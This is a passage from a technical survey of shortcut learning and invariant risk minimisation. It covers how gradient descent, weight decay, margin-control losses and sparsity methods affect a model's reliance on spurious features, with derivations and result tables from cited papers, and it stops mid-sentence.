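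Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem for this case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their input is $(Bz, y, \delta)$, where $y$ is the label, $z$ is a shortcut that usually equals $y$, $B$ is a scale factor above 1, and $\delta$ contains $d - 2$ independent noise features of variance 1. Given the second coordinate, the shortcut adds no information about the label.

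Let $k$ of the $n$ training examples have $z = -y$. The theorem states that, for constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ and large enough $n$, the minimum-norm separator relies more on the shortcut than on the invariant coordinate if

$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k\log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}.$$

This holds with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. When it does, the rule is right at most half the time on new examples where the shortcut is misleading, even though a perfect rule was available.

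The proof compares how large the weights must be to use the invariant coordinate with how large they must be to memorise the exceptions. Adding up the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives a direction that raises every exception's margin in proportion to $d$. It changes the other margins only by random amounts that grow with $\sqrt d$. In a high enough dimension, a rule can therefore correct the exceptions without misclassifying the majority. Because the scale factor $B$ is large, the rule needs only a small weight on the shortcut.

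The dimension must be large compared with the number of exceptions but can be smaller than the number of examples, so the failure does not require overparameterisation. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, 300 dimensions, $B = 10$ and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, logistic regression reached perfect training accuracy. The model's accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Dividing all the inputs by 10 gives a shortcut of $\pm 1$ and an invariant feature of $0.1y$, the same scales as in the 100-point example.

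### Rescaling the inputs

Changing the units of the features solves this problem when the learner can enlarge the invariant feature without enlarging the noise or the spurious feature. In the 100-point example, multiplying the invariant coordinate by 10 gives it the same scale as the spurious one. The minimum-norm separator then has weights of 0.95 and 0.04, and its average correct score after a reversal is 0.91.

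Standardising every coordinate (dividing it by its standard deviation) does not do this reliably. Suppose the noise is spread over 10,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Standardising multiplies the invariant feature by 10, leaves the spurious one almost unchanged and multiplies the noise by 100. The invariant rule's squared norm falls from 100 to 1, but such small weights are now enough to memorise the training points that the minimum-norm separator has a squared norm of only about 0.01. That separator misclassifies about 43% of new points like those in training and about half of them after a reversal.

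The features may not be separate coordinates either. In half of the 2019 paper's synthetic tests, Arjovsky and colleagues scrambled the variables with an orthogonal matrix. The scrambling preserves lengths and angles, so the minimum-norm separator makes the same predictions, but no single coordinate contains the invariant feature. If the learner in the 100-point example observes the sum and difference of the two features, each divided by $\sqrt2$, their standard deviations are about 0.77 and 0.64. Standardising these two coordinates but not the noise gives weights of 2.7 on the invariant feature and 0.65 on the spurious one. The average correct score after a reversal is still $-0.38$.

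Whitening is a stronger transformation that makes features uncorrelated as well as equal in variance. Whitening only the two signal directions gives weights of 9.9 and 0, because least squares on those two features alone already recovers the invariant rule. But the learner would have to know which two directions carry the signal. Whitening the whole input fails when there are at least as many dimensions as independent training examples, because it makes all the training inputs orthogonal and equally long. Their inner products then no longer indicate which examples resemble each other.

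In images, the scale of a feature depends partly on how many pixels it covers, even when every pixel is on the same scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable predictor.

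Hermann and colleagues found that linear models showed relatively little bias towards the larger of two features. They embedded two overlapping features in 100 dimensions, without extra noise, and trained on 3,200 examples. A linear model cannot separate such data, so its logistic loss has a finite minimum, and rescaling the features changes the weights at that minimum but not the predictions. Networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer were biased towards the larger feature, and deeper networks were more biased. In nonlinear networks, scale can therefore matter for reasons other than the size of the weights needed to memorise examples.

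Rescaling cannot remove every preference for a shortcut, even in a linear model. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained with squared error on clusters of examples, with so much data that they can treat the sample as a continuous distribution. If the cluster means are orthogonal, the direction of cluster $k$ contributes a score of size

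$$\frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}{V + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

at that cluster's mean $\mu_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. The target is 1. With means of length 2 and $V = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the data reaches 0.64 and one with 5% reaches only 0.17. With $V = 0.01$, they reach 0.99 and 0.95.

The shortcut holds in the larger clusters, so the noise within clusters tilts the rule towards the shortcut. Least squares with unlimited data makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the inputs, so changing the units does not affect this tilt. Lim and colleagues also show that the preference for the shortcut can persist when a penalty keeps the margins small, and conclude that a bias towards large margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning.

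## Which solution gradient descent and regularisers choose

Gradient descent tends to avoid rules that need large weights to reach a given margin, even when the training loss does not penalise the weights. If a linear rule separates the training data, scaling it up always lowers its logistic loss, so the weights keep growing throughout training. In a linear model, they grow in the maximum-margin direction. An invariant rule that needs large weights to reach a margin of 1 has a small margin per unit of weight, so gradient descent moves towards separating rules with a larger one.

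### The limit of gradient descent

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this convergence in 2018, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, restate the result for exponential and logistic losses. After training for a time $t$, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\ln(1+t) + \rho(t),$$

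where $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm separator and the length of $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$. The first term eventually dominates, so the direction of $w(t)$ approaches that of $\hat w$.

Under the exponential loss, gradient descent scales each training example's contribution to the update by $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the example's margin. This factor is 2.7 times as large for an example with margin 5 as for one with margin 6. Once the weights are ten times as large, the margins are 50 and 60 and the ratio is about 22,000. Late in training, almost all of the update therefore comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and it raises those margins. The IRMv1 penalty favours large margins for a similar reason.

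Convergence is very slow. A weight that should vanish shrinks relative to the others no faster than $1/\ln t$. Because the weights grow like $\ln t$, the weight vector takes about a trillion steps to reach twice the length it had after a million.

Puli and colleagues cite proofs of similar limits for Adam and RMSProp, two widely used variants of gradient descent. But the limit depends on the loss, and losses with polynomial rather than exponential tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

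### Norms that grow with the number of examples

A spurious correlation alone does not make the maximum-margin rule use the spurious feature. Suppose the invariant feature equals the label $y$, and the spurious feature equals $By$ with probability $p$ and $-By$ otherwise. There are only four possible inputs. If all four occur in training, the maximum-margin rule puts no weight on the spurious feature, even when $p$ is 0.99.

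Nagarajan and colleagues asked why models fail even on tasks that look this easy. They studied problems in which the invariant features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature is a separate coordinate that takes two values in training and is independent of the invariant features given the label. These restrictions rule out several more obvious causes of failure, such as a noisy invariant feature.

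They answer that separating real images takes larger weights as the number of images grows. They computed 50,000 random features of each MNIST image and found the minimum-norm separator between the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, for training sets of up to 6,400 images. The norm rose with the number of images, as it did for two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They do not explain this growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

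Let $V$ be the norm needed to fit all the training examples without the spurious feature. Let $v$ be the norm needed to fit only the minority (the examples on which the spurious feature is misleading) without misclassifying the rest. When the minority is small, $v$ is much smaller than $V$. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

A rule can exploit the gap by putting weight $1/B$ on the spurious feature, which adds 1 to the margin of each majority example and subtracts 1 from that of each minority example. Adding twice the weights that fit the minority then brings every margin to at least 1. The total norm is $\sqrt{1/B^2 + 4v^2}$, so the minimum-norm separator has at most this norm.

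Now suppose the separator's spurious weight $w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ contributes less than 1 to the margins. The other features have to supply at least $1 - Bw_{\mathrm{spu}}$ on every example, which takes a norm of at least $(1 - Bw_{\mathrm{spu}})V$. Comparing the two norms gives

$$B\,w_{\mathrm{spu}} \ \ge\ 1 - 2\sqrt{\left(\frac{v}{V}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4B^2V^2}},$$

provided that $v$ is less than roughly half the norm needed to fit the majority. (The printed theorem has $v/V$ where the proof gives its square, which makes the bound weaker but still true.) There is also an upper bound of $V/v - 1$, so the spurious weight disappears when the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset.

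If $v/V = 0.1$ and $BV$ is large, the spurious feature contributes at least 0.8. If an example has a margin of 1 and 0.8 of it comes from the spurious feature, reversing that feature changes the margin to $-0.6$. In the 100-point example, $v/V$ is about 0.31 and the lower bound is 0.37, while the actual contribution is 0.74.

Nagarajan and colleagues added a spurious feature of $\pm 100$ to the MNIST features, about a tenth of the norm of the rest of the input. They raised the share of training images on which the spurious feature matched the label from 50% to 100%, and tested the maximum-margin rule on images where the feature never matched. Accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation grew, which agrees with the direction of the theorem.

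However, a rule can put positive weight on the spurious feature without making errors. Puli and colleagues object that the theorem does not separate reliance on the invariant feature from reliance on noise. They give an example of a linear model that puts some weight on the spurious feature and still classifies every misleading test example correctly.

### Many weak spurious features

High-dimensional spurious features can dominate the maximum-margin rule even when each one is unreliable and no larger than the invariant feature. In an appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues consider one invariant feature equal to the label and $D$ spurious features of $\pm 1$. Each spurious feature agrees with the label independently, with a probability above $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{c}{2}$. For large enough $D$, the maximum-margin rule satisfies, with high probability,

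$$\frac{\|w_{\mathrm{spu}}\|}{w_{\mathrm{inv}}} \ \ge\ \frac{c\sqrt D}{2}.$$

The $\sqrt D$ arises when every spurious feature gets a weight of $1/\sqrt D$, which gives a weight vector of length 1. The average margin is then above $c\sqrt D$, while its variation from one example to the next stays at about 1. With enough features, the weighted sum classifies every training example correctly, leaving no exceptions to memorise, and its margin per unit of weight exceeds the invariant feature's.

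With 10,000 spurious features that each match the label 60% of the time, the norm of the spurious weight vector is at least 10 times the size of the invariant weight. Even if the spurious features become random rather than reversing their correlation with the label, they add noise with a standard deviation at least 10 times the invariant signal, and the error is about 46% or higher.

The paper's condition on $D$ is too weak. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires $D \ge 8\ln(n/\delta)/c^2$ for $n$ training examples and a failure probability of $\delta$. For 1,000 examples, $c = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 2,300 features.

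### Before the limit

Nobody trains forever, and a model can rely on a spurious feature for a very long time even if its limit does not. Nagarajan and colleagues call this second cause of failure a statistical skew. The problem with four inputs has an exact solution when $B = 1$, the loss is exponential, the weights start at zero and the steps are very small:

$$w_{\mathrm{inv}} + w_{\mathrm{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\mathrm{inv}} - w_{\mathrm{spu}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

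The left-hand sides are the margins of the majority and minority examples. For $p = 0.9$ the weights develop as follows.

| Training time $t$ | Invariant weight | Spurious weight | Ratio of spurious to invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight rises to $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, about 1.10, and never decreases. Its influence shrinks only because the invariant weight keeps growing. Reducing the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight to 0.01 would take a training time of about $10^{48}$.

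The model picks up the spurious feature at the start of training, when all examples have the same loss. The first step follows the average of $yx$, whose spurious component is $(2p-1)B$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for datasets where the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups. The ratio of the spurious part of the score to the invariant part shrinks as $1/\ln t$, multiplied by a factor that is zero at $p = \tfrac12$ and increases with $p$.

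In the table, the spurious weight causes no errors on the four training inputs, because the minority's margin is positive from the first step. This changes if the invariant feature is small. If it equals $0.1y$ instead of $y$, the spurious weight still settles near 1.10 almost immediately, but the invariant part of the score grows only as $\ln(1 + 0.006t)$ and does not overtake it until $t$ is about 330. If training stops before then, the model misclassifies every minority example. For an invariant feature of $0.01y$, $t$ must reach about 33,000, because the time required grows with the inverse square of the feature's scale.

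Nagarajan and colleagues looked for a statistical skew in neural networks using data without a geometric skew. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin rule, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

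### Weight decay in regression

Weight decay adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss, so it directly penalises rules with large weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, work out its effect for linear regression when the label depends only on the invariant features and noise. To measure reliance on spurious features, they keep an example's spurious features, replace its invariant features with those of an unrelated example, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. With pictures, this is like placing a truck on a boat's blue background and checking whether the output moves towards "boat".

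With more examples than weights and no weight decay, this covariance is zero on average, because least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error. Weight decay makes it positive. With Gaussian inputs, and with examples and dimensions growing in proportion, the covariance is close to what the weights

$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\,\theta^*$$

would give. Here $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the features, and $\tau$ is an effective penalty. It exceeds $\lambda$ when data are limited and equals $\lambda$ when they are not.

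The effect is much stronger when the invariant feature has a small scale. Suppose the label equals an invariant quantity with variance 1, and a spurious feature, also with variance 1, has a correlation of 0.8 with that quantity. The learner observes the invariant quantity either at full size or divided by 10. With unlimited data, the formula gives these coefficients per standard deviation of each feature.

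| $\lambda$ | Full size: invariant | Full size: spurious | One tenth: invariant | One tenth: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the full-size feature keeps most of its correct weight, but the small feature has almost none and the spurious feature replaces it. A stronger penalty eventually lowers the spurious coefficient too, because it shrinks every output towards zero.

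Users who tune $\lambda$ on ordinary test data will usually not choose $\lambda = 0$. Bombari and Mondelli prove that if the invariant features are uncorrelated with equal variances and the sample is large enough, the $\lambda$ with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on spurious features is positive and increases with $\lambda$. Some reliance lowers the test loss as long as the spurious correlation holds in the test data.

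Overparameterisation has a similar effect to weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli study a model with $p$ random nonlinear features of the input, where $p$ grows faster than the number of examples $n$. Its predictions approach those of a linear regression with penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2}\left(\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p}\right),$$

where $2d$ is the input dimension and $\mu_1^2$ and $\tilde\mu^2$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. This is positive even when $\lambda = 0$. In simulations with 800 input dimensions, 2,000 examples and no explicit weight decay, the common tanh activation gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on spurious features. An activation much closer to linear gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

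These theorems cover squared error, not classification. Small two-layer networks trained with almost no weight decay still relied on digit colour and photographic backgrounds, which is consistent with the theorems.

### Three regularisers on the same data

For classification, we can use the 100-point example to compare weight decay, early stopping and an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. The invariant coordinate is $0.1y$, the spurious coordinate matches the label on 95 points, and the noise is spread over 10,000 coordinates. The table shows how much each of the two features contributes to the score under the logistic loss.

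| Regulariser | Strong penalty, or stopping very early | Very weak penalty, or training very long |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | spurious part 90 times the invariant part | 4.5 times |
| Early stopping | 90 times | 4.5 times |
| L1 penalty | spurious coordinate only | invariant coordinate only |

Strong weight decay keeps the weights so small that they are proportional to the average of $yx$, which is 0.1 for the invariant coordinate and 0.9 for the spurious one. The first step of gradient descent is in the same direction. Weakening the penalty or training for longer leads to the minimum-norm separator, which is better but still fails when the spurious relation reverses.

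The L1 penalty is more extreme. When it is strong, it selects only the feature with the largest average of $yx$. For $\lambda$ between about 0.01 and 0.45, the solution uses only the spurious coordinate.

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the solution approaches the rule with the smallest sum of absolute weights that gives every point a margin of 1. Given one majority point and one exception, any spurious weight lowers the margin of one of the two, so the other coordinates have to add at least 1 to that point's margin. Each unit of weight adds 0.1 on the invariant coordinate but only about 0.01 on a typical noise coordinate. The smallest possible sum is therefore 10, with all the weight on the invariant coordinate.

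A large weight on the invariant feature is a disadvantage under some regularisers but not others. When the penalty squares the weights, a rule can memorise the training data with only a small penalty by spreading the memorisation over thousands of tiny weights. An L1 penalty sums the absolute values of the weights, so spreading the same total over more of them doesn't reduce it.

The result depends on the invariant feature being a single coordinate. After a random rotation of the input, the invariant rule has an L1 norm of about 800 and the minimum-norm separator has one of about 320, so the L1 penalty no longer favours the invariant rule. Photographs also lack such a coordinate, because the shape of a cow spans many pixels.

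### Asking for equal margins

Puli and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins is wrong when a stable feature determines the label. In their linear simulation with a scaled-up shortcut, after 50,000 passes through the data, the model was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut held and about 30% where it was misleading. The training loss had fallen to about $10^{-9}$, so a stuck optimiser did not cause the poor test accuracy.

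In this simulation, a rule that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove the converse for models with fewer dimensions than training examples. With probability 1, any linear rule that gives every training example the same positive margin puts all its weight on the stable feature. The weights on the noise cannot equalise the margins, because there are more examples than weights.

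They designed losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough:

- The $\sigma$-damped loss replaces the margin $m$ in the logistic loss with $m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $T$ a chosen temperature. It is lowest at a margin of about $1.28T$. (The paper gives $0.278T$, which is the value of the damped margin at that point.)
- The $\sigma$-stitch loss equals the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and rises again beyond it as a mirror image.
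- The marg-log loss adds $\lambda\ln(1 + f^2)$ to the logistic loss, where $f$ is the model's score.
- Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced earlier for a different reason, adds $\lambda f^2$.

In the simulation, these losses raised test accuracy to 100% or nearly so, usually within 5,000 passes. Puli and colleagues then trained networks on CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups act as a shortcut for toxicity. They compared their losses with JTT and CNC, two methods that first train an ERM model and use its behaviour to guess which examples contradict the shortcut. The 2023 results are worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over two runs. The researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data for the first three columns of figures, and used only the class labels for the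 last three.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Civil­Comments | CelebA, no group labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| $\sigma$-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| $\sigma$-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |
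| marg-log | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

All four losses beat ERM on every dataset, and their advantage over JTT and CNC is clearest without group labels. However, the results come from only two runs, and ERM's results on CelebA in the first column had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

The theorem does not explain these gains. The networks were overparameterised, and an overparameterised model can give every example the same margin in many ways. The minimum-norm separator in the 100-point example gives every point the same margin while relying on the spurious coordinate. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins do not determine a unique rule when the model is overparameterised. They suggest that combining their losses with weight decay selects a better rule in practice.

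### Learning rates and weight decay in networks

Regularisation sometimes helps networks where the linear theory predicts harm. Puli and colleagues found that a weight-decay coefficient of $10^{-8}$ raised test accuracy to about 50% in a linear simulation with 800 dimensions and 1,000 examples. Stronger weight decay made accuracy lower than with no weight decay, as expected when the stable feature needs a larger weight than the shortcut.

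On CelebA, by contrast, the choice of learning rate and weight decay changed ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and larger values did better. The best model came from the 13th pass through the data, when its loss was still about 0.4 both on examples where the shortcut held and on examples where it was misleading. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values make training unstable and so keep the margins from growing. If so, the settings helped by preventing a close fit, and the result is weak evidence about which close fit the network would otherwise have reached. A network can also enlarge a small feature in its earlier layers, so the linear account of weight size may not apply to networks.

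In 2025, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks ranging from fully connected models to large residual networks on images with built-in shortcuts (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*). In one dataset, each image contains a dimmer digit that determines the label and a brighter digit that matches the label in all but 2.5% of the training images. Accuracy on test images without the shortcut tended to rise with the learning rate, and the networks trained at high rates responded more to the dim digit. These networks also kept more of their accuracy after the researchers removed some of their units.

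Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect partly to confident mistakes on the training images that contradict the shortcut. This is an experimental finding. The linear convergence theorem does not predict it, because under that theorem any sufficiently small step size eventually leads to the same direction.

The evidence that geometric skew affects networks is also indirect. Networks have no simple equivalent of the minimum-norm separator, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far the weights moved from their starting values before the network fitted the data. The distance grew with the number of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images when the learning rate was fixed, but levelled off on CIFAR-10 when the learning rate decayed.

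One of their experiments shows that a spurious feature can be easy to miss. They tinted training photographs of cats and dogs independently of the label, making nearly all bluish and about 20 greenish. When every test image was greenish, a residual network's accuracy dropped by 20 points or more. The tint did not predict the label, but the difference between the blue and green channels did. In a bluish image, this difference is the original picture at about 90% brightness, and in a greenish image it is the negative of that. A rule that uses the difference therefore works on almost all the training images and fails on the test images.

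### Adding an invariance penalty

The theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues, Puli and colleagues, and Bombari and Mondelli concern training without an invariance penalty, so they do not show whether adding one would change the outcome. In the 100-point example, adding one would not favour the invariant rule. At equal margins, the invariant rule and the minimum-norm separator have the same loss and invariance penalty, but the invariant rule has a larger weight norm. An objective that also includes weight decay is therefore lower for the separator, whatever the invariance penalty's coefficient.

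Simulations support the same conclusion for gradient descent without weight decay. When Wald and colleagues increased the dimension until their linear models interpolated, IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ERM.

Margin-control losses can keep the margins small enough for the penalty to matter, but this alone does not make the penalty favour the invariant feature. With $T = 1$, the $\sigma$-damped loss is lowest at a margin of 1.28, exactly where the logistic IRMv1 penalty is largest. If every example has that margin, the penalty is the same in every environment and for every set of features, so it would only push the network to change the size of its outputs. The penalty can differ between features only if the examples that contradict the shortcut still have different margins from the rest.

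## Methods proposed to restore invariance in high dimensions

An invariance penalty can lose its effect once a model fits every training example, and researchers have tried several remedies. Sparse methods limit the number of features or weights so the model cannot fit every example. Distribution extrapolation changes the penalty. Last-layer retraining refits the last layer on fresh data, and subsampling removes the imbalance that made the spurious feature useful.

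### Limiting the number of features

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds a limit on model size to the IRM objective. In the paper's linear analysis, the label depends on $d_{\mathrm{inv}}$ invariant features. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between the two training environments. All other features are pure noise. The representation is a mask that keeps or deletes each feature.

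A model that keeps more features than there are training examples can fit every example. Noise features count towards this total, so invariance can fail even when only a few features are spurious.

A mask that may keep only $K$ features, with $K$ far below the number of examples, usually leaves some errors, and the penalty then depends on which features remain. Zhou and colleagues set $K = d_{\mathrm{inv}}$ and claim that the correct mask has a lower loss than every other allowed mask, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each environment supplies more than

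$$Q_1 + Q_2\ln(d/\delta)$$

examples. Here $d$ is the total number of features, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ do not depend on it. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles $\ln d$.

Two environments are enough in this model, however many spurious features there are. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold does not apply because a mask cannot combine features. In their example with means $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, the false solution projected two spurious features onto one direction. If a mask keeps both features, their best weights are $(4,2)$ in one environment and $(2,4)$ in the other, which violates the invariance constraint. Two environments are enough only if the features are separate coordinates and the noise in every spurious feature changes between environments.

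The proof also contained errors. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, point out that it confuses sample and population quantities and omits a term that arises when the selected features do not fully explain the label. Their corrected analysis uses a loss-difference penalty, apparently the one that their introduction calls IdepRM:

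$$\sum_e \hat R^e(v) + \rho\sum_e\Big(\hat R^e(v) - \min_u \hat R^e(u)\Big).$$

Here $\hat R^e$ is the loss on the sample from environment $e$, and $u$ ranges over all weights on the same selected features. The term in brackets is how much an environment would gain from having its own classifier. With unlimited data it is zero for the invariant features and positive for a selection that includes a spurious feature whose noise level varies. Sampling error can hide that difference, but it shrinks as the sample grows. Du and Banerjee prove that the correct selection wins if each environment has at least on the order of

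$$\mathrm{poly}(d_{\mathrm{inv}})\,\log(|\mathcal E|\,d/\delta)$$

examples, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and "poly" stands for some polynomial.

The theorem relies on comparing all possible feature selections, which is rarely practical. There are about $3\times10^{20}$ ways to choose just 10 features out of 512. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) proves a similar selection result for linear models, and its estimator also requires a search over subsets.

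### When the invariant signal is spread out

The guarantees require every invariant feature to explain a minimum share of the label's variance. Suppose the label is the sum of $m$ independent invariant features, each with variance $1/m$, and noise with variance 1. Replacing one invariant feature with a noise feature raises the true squared error by $1/m$. But in a sample of $n$ examples, the best of $d$ noise features lowers the training error by roughly $2\ln d/n$ by chance. With $d = 10{,}000$, selecting the correct features therefore requires roughly 180 examples for $m = 10$, 1,800 for $m = 100$ and 18,000 for $m = 1{,}000$.

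A budget that is too small does more damage. With 100 such features and $K = 10$, the best invariant selection explains only a tenth of the signal and has a squared error of 1.9. A single spurious feature equal to the label plus noise of variance 1 has an error of 0.67. This gap is almost four times what it would be if the model could keep all 100 invariant features, and the penalty would have to outweigh it.

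The selected subset of features may not be invariant. If the invariant features are correlated with one another and the correlation changes between environments, the best weights on a subset also change, because those weights partly account for the omitted features. If the input mixes the features, as pixels do, the invariant signal may not be confined to a few coordinates.

### Training a sparse network

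For networks, Zhou and colleagues apply the mask to individual weights. Each weight has a probability of being kept, which starts at 1. At every training step, the algorithm draws a random mask, using a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. It then updates the weights and probabilities, adjusting the probabilities to keep their sum within the budget. A final random draw gives the sparse network.

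The researchers compared this with MRM, an earlier method that trains a dense network first and prunes it afterwards. Pruning at that stage can permanently delete invariant features that the dense network did not use. The table gives test accuracies from 2022, in per cent. The first two columns of figures are for 20,000 Colored MNIST images, and the last two are for ResNet-18.

| Method | Colored MNIST, width 160 | Colored MNIST, width 640 | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
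|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.6 | 24.8 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| IRMv1 | 62.4 | 36.8 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| MRM | 65.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Sparse IRM | 65.9 | 68.5 | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| ERM without the shortcut | 67.3 | 71.6 | 87.9 | 83.7 |

Widening the network lowered IRMv1's accuracy by about 26 points but slightly improved Sparse IRM's. The paper's headline gain of "up to 29%" matches Sparse IRM's lead over MRM on ColoredObject, where MRM did worse than ordinary IRMv1. Sparse IRM beat Bayesian IRM, the strongest competitor there, by 9.3 points. Sparsity without the IRM penalty hardly helped, since sparse ERM reached only 54.4%.

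In another test, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's colour from the learned features. Its accuracy was 89% with IRMv1's features and 50%, no better than guessing, with Sparse IRM's.

The linear theorem does not fully explain these results. The algorithm as printed keeps half of the weights, which leaves about 330,000 in the widest network. That is still enough to memorise the data, which contains at most 50,000 images. Even so, on a ten-class version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, the widest Sparse IRM network stopped at 79% training accuracy, while IRMv1 reached 90%. The random masks may themselves make memorisation harder, because the network has to fit a memorised example under a different mask at each step.

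### Hard thresholding

Du and Banerjee use iterative hard thresholding to avoid the search over subsets, and they apply it only to the last layer. After each gradient step, the algorithm keeps the $s$ weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Because the earlier layers do not change, the method also works with pretrained networks.

They prove a bound on the distance between the resulting weights and the best invariant rule. One part shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{inv}}\log d/n}$. The other part, $\sigma_{\mathrm{inv}}/\kappa_s$, contains no $n$, so the bound alone does not show that the algorithm selects exactly the right features.

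Ranking features by weight size can select the wrong ones early in training. In the 100-point example, with the noise spread over 10,000 coordinates, the first gradient step from zero is nine times as large on the spurious coordinate as on the invariant one. With $s = 1$ and squared error alone, the algorithm keeps the spurious coordinate and never replaces it, although only the invariant coordinate fits all the points by itself. With $s = 2$ it keeps both, and the weights gradually move to $(10, 0)$, the invariant rule. The algorithm therefore sometimes needs to keep more coordinates than the invariant rule uses, and the theorem allows $s$ to be a multiple of $d_{\mathrm{inv}}$.

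The paper also proposes projecting the weights onto the set of vectors whose L1 norm is below a limit. This would be faster than searching over subsets, but it limits the size of the weights as well as their number. In the 100-point example, any limit below 10 excludes the invariant rule.

In the 2025 experiments, hard thresholding performed best on one dataset and Sparse IRM's random masks on the other.

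| Method | CIFAR photographs joined to digits, ResNet-18 (%) | Ten-class Colored MNIST, width 390 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9 | 28.3 |
| IRMv1 | 52.9 | 58.9 |
| IRMv1 with random masks | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| IRMv1 with hard thresholding | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| ERM without the shortcut | 77.9 | 71.4 |

Hard thresholding added about 4% to the training time on the photographs, compared with 23% for the random masks. But the sparse models in that experiment kept 88% of the weights, far more than would be expected from a theorem about a small set of invariant features. On the ten-class data, the masked network reached 92.2% training accuracy, higher than ERM's. In Zhou and colleagues' own experiment at the same width, it had reached only 78.4%. So sparsity does not always prevent memorisation, and the benefit of these methods may partly come from something else.

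A related approach limits the information in the representation rather than the number of features. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021) derives its bottleneck term from a version of IRM limited to one feature.

### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, keep the dense model and change the penalty. They first prove a condition under which IRMv1 accepts any predictor, including one built on spurious features. Let $g_e$ be the derivative of the risk in environment $e$ as the output is scaled up, and let $L$ limit how fast that derivative can change. If the training risks add up to at most $\delta$ and no risk can be negative, then

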